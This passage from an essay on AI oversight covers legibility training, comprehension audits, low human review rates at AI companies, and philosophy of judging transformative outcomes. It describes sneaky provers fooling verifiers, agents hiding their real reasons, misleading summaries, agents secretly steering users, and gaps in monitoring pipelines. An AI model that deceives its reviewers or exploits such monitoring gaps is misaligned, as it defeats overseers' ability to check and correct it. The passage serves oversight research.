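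The time limit made the readers weaker than the model in one respect, but almost anyone could solve these problems with a few minutes and a pencil. The experiment therefore shows that training can make work quicker to check, and provides much less evidence about work that people couldn't check in any amount of time.

The size of the gap between prover and verifier also mattered. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable. Asked about Shawna's father, one such prover wrote at length about "useful concepts" and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could more easily predict its mistakes. Both failures may be due to poor settings, but they suggest that the method works only within a certain range of gaps. Nobody knows whether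 the gap between a superhuman planner and its reviewers would fall within that range.

The method also needs an answer key, because the rewards depend on which solutions are correct. Developers training a system to write plans would often lack one. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, the prover eventually learned in each round to convince the verifier with wrong answers, and the researchers stopped when accuracy fell below 20%. People's judgments didn't improve over the rounds either, though this result comes from the same flawed pilot.

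### Solving first and explaining afterward

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had made the loss in accuracy larger than necessary by having one model solve problems and explain its solutions in the same text. They suggested letting one model solve problems in any form and training a second to make its work readable. Kim and Lee tried this with small open models. They trained a *solver* only to get the right answer, then trained a *translator* to rewrite the solution so that a weaker verifier could check it, while keeping the solver's answer.

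| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained with the older method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost vanished. But Kim and Lee point out that the older method may have done so badly here partly because its prover had no room to think before writing its proof. They also didn't test whether people could check the translations, reporting only that these generally became shorter and better organized.

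Kim and Lee call a translation *faithful* if it ends with the same answer as the solver's work, even if the steps are entirely different. This does no harm in mathematics, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how the solver found the answer. Kirchner and colleagues likewise call a solution legible if people can tell whether it is right, regardless of how the model reasoned.

It matters more for plans and decisions, where the written reasons seldom settle the question by themselves. Suppose the loan agent that secretly relied on nationality had a translator. If the agent rejected an English applicant, the translator could write that her expenses were close to her income. A reviewer could confirm this in seconds, but the agent would have approved a Welsh applicant with the same figures.

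A reviewer can test whether a planner's stated reason drove its decision by changing the fact it cites and seeing whether the decision changes. If a planner says it chose a supplier for its fast delivery, she can ask for a new plan in which that supplier takes twice as long to deliver. If the planner still chooses that supplier but now cites its prices, speed probably wasn't the reason. However, an adversarial planner that recognized the test could pass it.

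Training only the translator to satisfy the verifier also leaves the solver's working as a second, messier source of evidence. Kirchner and colleagues worried that training a model's own working to look good might teach it to hide its intentions there.

### Allowing only plans that people understand

People could make legibility a requirement and carry out a plan only if they understand it. MONA encourages legible plans by rewarding steps whose use a reviewer can foresee, but this rule would apply however developers had trained the planner. The rule is stricter than requiring a check, because a check doesn't always require understanding. A mathematician can accept a machine-checked proof without following it, and a forecaster can rely on a model because it has predicted many storms.

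The rule needs a test of understanding, because people are poor judges of how well they understand something. The programmers who missed silent faults were almost as confident as those who fixed them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes such a test for companies whose AI systems do much of their research. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and gives the people responsible for it short notice to come in. They spend up to about 90 minutes explaining what it does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer the auditor's questions.

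How much they need to understand depends on the subject.

| Level required | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and the process that led to it |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | What happens inside the AI model and why it behaves as it does |

The last row makes the audit possible, because nobody can fully explain why a large AI model behaves as it does, and people don't fail for lacking knowledge that the whole field lacks.

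A single critical gap is enough to fail. The company must then pause any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team shows that it has caught up. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Bodkin and colleagues want no penalties for individuals, so that people will admit what they don't know.

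Auditors would sample the work, which is better for detecting a general decline in understanding than for finding a particular bad change. If people fail to understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand 5%, the chance is about 58%, and it would take 90 audits to reach 99%. With 17 audits, any one change among 1,000 would have only a 1.7% chance of being checked. Auditors could improve these odds by choosing work that looks neglected.

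No company has tried these audits. Auditors who depend on a company for access or income may hesitate to fail it. Contributors may also cram for an audit, though the short notice makes this harder. Bodkin and colleagues propose starting with a trial that doesn't bind the company to stop anything.

The hospital could use a small version of this. Before the manager signs, someone who didn't work on the plan could ask her what happens on Monday morning if the copy of the records is only half finished, and which old servers she would need to switch back on. If neither she nor anyone on her team can answer, the hospital isn't ready to approve the plan.

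### How much people read now

AI companies are far from such a rule. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the companies have disclosed. The paper, from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, estimates that people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside the companies.

On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people review roughly one in every one to two million. OpenAI's reports imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its coding agents' sessions reaches a person.

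These numbers count reviews that look for misbehavior. Engineers also read some of the work they ask agents for, so people see more of it than the figures suggest. But this reading is also becoming harder to keep up with. Anthropic's model Claude now writes more than 90% of the code the company adds to its systems, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review was already the bottleneck when the share was lower. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

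They also measured review in public AI projects from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor nearly tripled the amount of code submitted. For changes without signs of AI use, the share that another person reviewed stayed at about 80%, but reviewers wrote less than half as many comments per thousand lines. The drop in comments was larger for changes with signs of AI use. This is only suggestive, since fewer comments could mean cleaner code, but it is consistent with the skimming that developers described to Dhanorkar and colleagues.

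An expert could probably understand most of this code. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm people long before the work becomes too hard for experts to understand. If they are right, the rule would first fail because people lack the time to follow it.

### What the rule protects and what it gives up

The rule works best against plans that succeed in a way their reviewers would reject if they saw it. A reviewer who understood why the SmartVault's cameras would keep showing a diamond would know about the photograph. The rule would also exclude Yudkowsky's nanotechnology plan, since nobody could explain what the proteins do after they leave the beaker.

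Reviewers would also stay in practice. Mitchell and colleagues warn that supervising agents erodes the skills it requires, and some experimental evidence supports this. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned it without AI.

However, people can understand a plan completely and still miss its harm. Chemists understood how Midgley's refrigerant cooled a room, and the hospital manager could explain every step of her plan but had never heard of the allergy script. Understanding a plan helps people find only the harms that follow from something they know.

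The drawback of requiring people to understand an AI system's work before using it is clearest with results they could use sooner. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to settle a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read the agents' text full-time. If people had to understand all of that work first, nobody could use the result, even though a computer has checked the proof.

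Exceptions for machine-checked proofs and for drugs tested in stages would reduce that drawback. In both cases another check takes the place of understanding, so the rule would matter most for plans that people can neither specify exactly nor test safely.

For those plans, the rule may be worth following despite its drawbacks. Suppose a plan that people understand is worth 100, and a cleverer one that nobody understands is worth 120 but carries some extra chance of a disaster that would do 1,000 worth of harm. The simpler plan is better if that extra chance is above 2%. Reviewers who can't follow the cleverer plan will struggle to tell whether the chance is 0.1% or 10%.

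Competition makes it harder for companies to slow down so that people can follow an AI's work. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person, so they would finish five times as fast without the waiting. A company that insisted on understanding everything would fall behind one that didn't, which is why Bodkin and colleagues think requirements that bind all the competing companies would be the strongest protection.

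### Understanding by a team, or from a summary

No single person understands everything in a large hospital or a modern aircraft, so a team passes a comprehension audit if each important aspect has at least one member who can answer for it. If that person leaves, Bodkin and colleagues would give those who build on the work a fixed time, such as two months, to show that they understand it.

A team can meet this standard for every part of a plan and still miss an effect that arises only when the parts interact. Three people could each explain one of the pharmacy changes perfectly, and the antibiotic would still run out. The audit partly covers this, because someone has to be able to answer its questions about how the components work together. For the pharmacy plan, that person would need to know the stock level, the ordering schedule and the delivery time. The standard is therefore reasonable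 if the team also makes someone responsible for explaining how the parts of the plan connect.

Understanding a summary is a much weaker check than understanding the full plan, because a summary can reach the same conclusion while leaving out the step that matters. People at Anthropic review 50 transcripts each week that have already passed through automated filters and AI summaries, and the company said it had not extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review. The reviewers' chance of finding a problem depends almost entirely on the filters. If 100 of the week's 100,000 flagged transcripts were serious and reviewers received 50 at random, they would see a serious one about once every 20 weeks.

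Small losses at each stage also add up. Suppose the monitors flag 90% of serious faults, the filters pass on 80% of those, the summaries show 80% of the faults that remain, and the reviewer recognizes 85% of the faults she sees. She would catch about 49% of the serious faults.

An accurate summary, like an accurate debater, can also steer people by leaving things out. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which AI agents were secretly told to favor one option, and the people using them chose it 86% of the time. Some would have chosen that option anyway, so the figure overstates the agents' influence by an unknown amount.

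Reviewers can make summaries safer by reading some of the full plans, chosen at random after the planner has written the summaries, and comparing the two. This would probably expose a planner that often misrepresents its plans, but not one that misrepresents only a single important plan.

Companies could also test monitors and human reviewers together by planting faults in agents' work and counting how many get past both. Pistillo and colleagues point out that US airports already do something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, but they know of no published test of this kind for people who review AI agents' work.

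## Judging an outcome no one has experienced

A reviewer who knows exactly what a plan will bring about still has to decide whether the outcome is good. A hospital manager considering software that records what each nurse does can visit a hospital that already uses it. When no one has experienced the outcome, the reviewer has no such example to examine, and the outcome may also change what people want.

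Suppose a superhuman planner proposes to end loneliness and most violence with a harmless virus that spreads like a cold. Anyone who catches it will feel the emotions of people nearby as strongly as their own, for life. The planner forecasts that everyone will catch it within a year, that violence will fall by 90%, and that nobody will be able to hide a feeling from the person beside them. It also forecasts that 98% of people will say afterward that they are glad. Even if all of this is right, and nobody has tampered with the evidence as in the SmartVault, the reviewer still has to decide whether to approve the plan.

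### Choosing whether to become a vampire

The philosopher L. A. Paul examined choices like this in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, which opens with a story about vampires. *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul, 2019) retells it. Dracula offers you a single chance to become a vampire. You have looked into it for a long time, and the vampires you met were charming and all recommended it. A friend who used to find drinking blood disgusting is now a vampire and is sure you will be happy, but he says you have to become one to understand why. In her talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines that all your friends and family have already become vampires and love it.

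Paul distinguishes two ways in which a new experience can change someone. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches her something that no description could, as when a person who has never seen color sees red for the first time. It is *personally transformative* if it changes what she cares about most. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is probably only epistemically transformative. Having a child is often both, and Paul reserves the term *transformative experience* for experiences that are both.

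Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. To choose rationally in the usual way, a person estimates how good each possible outcome would be and how likely it is, then picks the option that is best on average.
2. In many large choices, how good an outcome is depends partly on what it is like to live it.
3. Nobody can know what a new kind of experience is like before having it.
4. The person therefore can't estimate how good that outcome would be.
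5. The experience will also change what she wants, so even a correct estimate would leave her unsure whether to use her present preferences or her later ones.

The argument doesn't cover every reason for or against a plan. If the virus killed one person in ten, the reviewer could reject the plan without knowing what shared feeling is like. Paul's problem arises when the remaining question is whether the new life would be better to live.

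Critics have mostly attacked step 3. Rebecca Chan describes several of their arguments in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. Some argue that someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling knows something about being a parent, and that someone who has eaten red and green grapes can guess what a yellow one is like. Paul accepts that similar experiences can teach a person what she needs to know, but says that becoming a parent would then not be transformative for her. The critics' case is weakest for extreme changes, such as gaining a new sense.

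The virus falls somewhere in between. Most people have sat with a grieving friend and felt some of the grief, so they have a rough idea of what the virus would do to one conversation. They have much less idea of what marriage, politics or adolescence would be like if nobody could hide a feeling.

### Relying on people who went first

People facing a new experience usually ask others who have had it. They may not learn what it is like, but they can learn how much others valued it. The philosophers Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa give the example of a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, though nobody can describe it, so it seems perfectly reasonable to look.

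Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, shows how to use such reports in a calculation. Richard Pettigrew, who had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, supposes that 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. The average is

0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

so he should apply to adopt only if he values a child-free life at less than −0.8. In this invented example seven parents in ten are glad, but the unhappy ones are unhappy enough to outweigh them.

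Paul objects that someone who chooses from statistics about other people isn't really making the decision for herself. Pettigrew replies that he consults the statistics because they are evidence about his own values. Sarah Moss worries that they may be poor evidence. Suppose half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who declined pain relief do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will decline it can't rely on the figure of one half. This is a fair warning, but Pettigrew points out that a doctor who relies on trial results has the same difficulty.

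The vampire example raises a more serious objection. People who look into the mystery box still want the same things afterward, so their reports show that the experience was good by standards they already had. But vampires judge by new standards, and Paul suggests that Dracula's bite may have twisted their desires. The vampires are sincere, but they would perhaps be just as enthusiastic if becoming a vampire were a terrible mistake.

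Nobody has caught the planner's virus yet, so the reviewer has only the forecast that 98% of people will be glad they did. How much this forecast should change her mind depends on whether people would be glad even if the virus made their lives worse. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that shared feeling makes life better or worse. If people would be glad 98% of the time when it was better and only 20% of the time when it was worse, the forecast should raise her confidence that it is better from 50% to about 83%. If the virus would make 98% of people glad either way, she should stay at 50%. A different virus that made everyone content with whatever happened to them would get an even higher rating.

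Being glad about a choice afterwards doesn't always show that it was right, even when nothing has distorted the person's desires. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who wants a baby but has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and be glad she conceived when she did. But she would be just as glad about a child conceived later, so her gladness can't justify conceiving now. Pettigrew concludes that she should wait, because at present she much prefers to have a child without the cancer.

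### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul's own answer is that people can choose rationally by basing the choice on whether they want to find out what the new life is like and who they would become, without predicting whether they will enjoy it. Bykvist (2015) explains in a review of Paul's book, *Transformative Experience*, that the discovery has to be worth something to them whether the experience turns out good or bad.

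Pettigrew objects that this leaves out most of what people care about. Someone deciding whether to have a child also cares whether the child's life and her own will go well. If she may ignore those questions because she can't answer them, she could just as well ignore everything except, say, how beautiful the result would be. The philosopher Agnes Callard adds that curiosity can't help someone choose between two transformations.

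These objections are stronger when a reviewer is choosing for other people. She may be curious about shared feeling, but billions of others are not, and approving the plan would change their lives to satisfy her curiosity. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi argues that people have a moral duty not to interfere when others choose for themselves who to become. The virus would take that choice from everyone. Valuing discovery also gives her a reason to approve almost any sufficiently unfamiliar plan.

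### Giving weight to later selves

Pettigrew answers step 5 by counting both sets of preferences. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for the group. He thinks that self should choose the option with the highest weighted average of how the different selves value it.

One of his characters, Aneri, is choosing between careers as a police officer and a conservation officer. She values conservation work at 6 and always will. Police work is worth 2 to her now, but if she joins the police her values will adapt to the job and she will come to value it at 18. If she gives her future self a weight of w, police work is worth

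2 × (1 − w) + 18 × w

and this is more than 6 when w is more than 25%.

The method has an advantage over relying on reports, because Aneri's present doubts still count. But it works only if the numbers that different selves use can be compared. If the future officer uses bigger numbers, so that her 18 is worth only 9 on Aneri's present scale, the weight needed rises to 57%. Pettigrew proposes ways to put the numbers on one scale, but whether they succeed is uncertain. Paul has also objected that the method treats a person's future selves as if they were other people.

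Now suppose that, before the virus changes them, people value their present life at 6 and life with shared feeling at 2. The table shows how much weight the values of their changed selves would need for the plan to score higher than present life.

| How changed people would value the new life | Weight they need for the plan to win |
|---|---|
| 9 | More than 57% |
| 18 | More than 25% |
| 42 | More than 10% |
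| 402 | More than 1% |

If the values of people's later selves get any fixed weight, a planner can get its plan approved by changing people until they love the result enough. Pettigrew anticipates a similar problem and suggests that later selves should count for less the further their values are from a person's present ones, so that an extreme change reduces the weight of the selves who approve of it.

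This is probably the right correction, but it is hard to apply to a whole population. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew says that people's duties to their other selves leave them a lot of freedom in setting the weights. One person can use that freedom as she sees fit, but a reviewer would have to choose a single set of weights for everyone, including those who would give their changed selves no weight at all.

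### What people would want if they were wiser

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI safety, suspects that human values fail in unfamiliar situations much as machine learning systems do. An image recognition program can be accurate on pictures like those it learned from and absurdly wrong on others, and someone who searches for its mistakes can find pictures that fool it. People also formed their values in a narrow range of circumstances. Dai thinks their judgments may be close to random outside that range, and that an AI system searching for whatever people would most like could end up finding outcomes they misjudge, even if its developers had made it helpful.

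Dai gives the example of a player who finds that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to have feelings. The player has to decide whether it is acceptable to switch the game off, whether saving it first would help if they never plan to resume it, and whether it matters if an identical copy is running elsewhere. Leaving the game on could also be wrong, because the computer might do far more good running something else.

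The best reply is that, besides relying on instinct, people can reason, notice when a question confuses them, and decline to act. Human reasoning has also worked far outside the conditions in which it evolved. Dai agrees that instinct and reasoning can correct each other, but doubts that they would withstand a system searching for arguments that get past both. Confusion is therefore a good reason to reject a plan, but feeling sure is a weaker reason to approve one.

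Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that an AI predict what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we wish to be, and take that as its goal rather than rely on our present judgment. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, it would make this prediction for humanity as a whole and look for the wishes that converge. A reviewer could then ask whether those wiser people would approve of the virus.

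But Paul's problem applies to the wiser people too. If they have never lived with shared feeling, they don't know what it is like. If the system gives them that experience in its prediction, it may change what they want, and they would then be like vampires recommending the bite. The order of their experiences could matter as well. Suppose that people who live with shared feeling come to prefer it, and people who then live alone for years come to prefer privacy. The prediction would depend on which experience came last, and someone would have to choose the order. The reviewer also couldn't check the prediction, so she would be trusting the system that made it.

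Christiano's version leaves more of this to people. An AI system would need only a rough understanding of how people want to think through what is good. Without working out the answer itself, it would defer to what they concluded after reflecting for a long time while protected from threats and manipulation. They would choose which experiences to have along the way. This deals with part of the objection to Yudkowsky's proposal, since nobody else would decide the order of those experiences.

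But someone would still have to decide what counts as protection. Dai points out that nobody knows how to draw a clear line between manipulating people and giving them useful information. Isolating people from outside influence would also cut them off from anyone who could correct them. And if real people do the reflecting, their answer may come decades after the reviewer needs it.

### Approving only plans that keep choices open

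A reviewer doesn't need to know in advance how people will judge an outcome if the plan lets them change course once they have experienced it. She could approve only plans that leave people able to go back, or to choose something else, without a loss they couldn't bear. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested similar steps for personal decisions, such as living with someone before marrying them. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays about the long-term future, lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open.

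The virus fails this test because it is permanent and nobody can refuse it. The reviewer could reject the plan and ask for a version that passes. Suppose the planner then offers a pill that produces the same shared feeling for a week. She approves a trial in which 1,000 volunteers take it for a year, then stop for six months before anyone decides what to do next.

At the end of the year, 900 of them want to continue. After six months without the pill, 550 still do. The other 350 probably wanted to continue because of the pill's influence, and a trial without the break would have counted them in the pill's favor. The 550 are better witnesses than any vampire because they have lived both ways and are judging after returning to the old one. The reviewer also learns what the 450 disliked, which she could not have learned from a plan that changed everyone at once.

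A thousand volunteers can't show what a whole society with shared feeling would be like, because most people they meet don't have it. The reviewer could extend the trial to a town and then a region, pausing each time.

The test can do harm, because refusing a plan can be irreversible too. If the pill would prevent 100,000 killings a year, a million preventable killings would happen during ten years of trials. Either choice closes off some possibilities, so the reviewer has to compare what each one rules out. Caution is easiest to defend when waiting does little harm and the plan would change the people who would later have to judge it.

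### When people can go back but no longer want to

Paul points out that a choice can seem reversible when it isn't, because nobody can undo having had an experience. The pill wears off in a week, but volunteers who stop taking it still remember what everyone around them felt. Some may find ordinary conversation unbearably lonely and wish they had never tried the pill. Some of the 550 may want to continue because the year changed them permanently.

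People may also be free to stop but never do so. If 95% of a town is still taking the pill after five years, the townspeople may have learned that shared feeling is better, or the pill may have removed their wish for privacy. The figure would be the same in both cases. Stopping may also have become too hard, if employers expect everyone to be able to feel what their colleagues feel.

The difficulty remains when change comes in small steps. Carel and Kidd (2019) argue in *Expanding transformative experience* that many transformative experiences build up gradually. Suppose a town raises the dose every year, and each increase reduces the value people place on privacy by a tenth. At each annual review, residents compare their lives with the year before and find little to object to. After ten years, they value privacy only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, as much as they did at the start. The people who began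 the trial might have rejected that outcome if it had been offered to them all at once.

The reviewer can guard against this drift by comparing each stage with the values people had at the start, and by writing down in advance what would end the trial. But this gives people at the start authority over the people they become. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that it will change him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. If she holds him to this, she might be protecting him from corruption or stopping him from learning. A town that binds itself to its original values runs the same risk. A scheduled break in the trial is a better safeguard than conditions fixed in advance, because people can then decide for themselves after the trial's effects on them have worn off.

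Even breaks stop working after a generation, because children who grow up with shared feeling will never have known the old life. For them, stopping would be the transformative experience. If the town waits 25 years to make its final decision, many voters will be judging privacy without having lived with it, just as people today judge the virus. The reviewer would have to schedule that decision while most of the town still remembers life with and without shared feeling.
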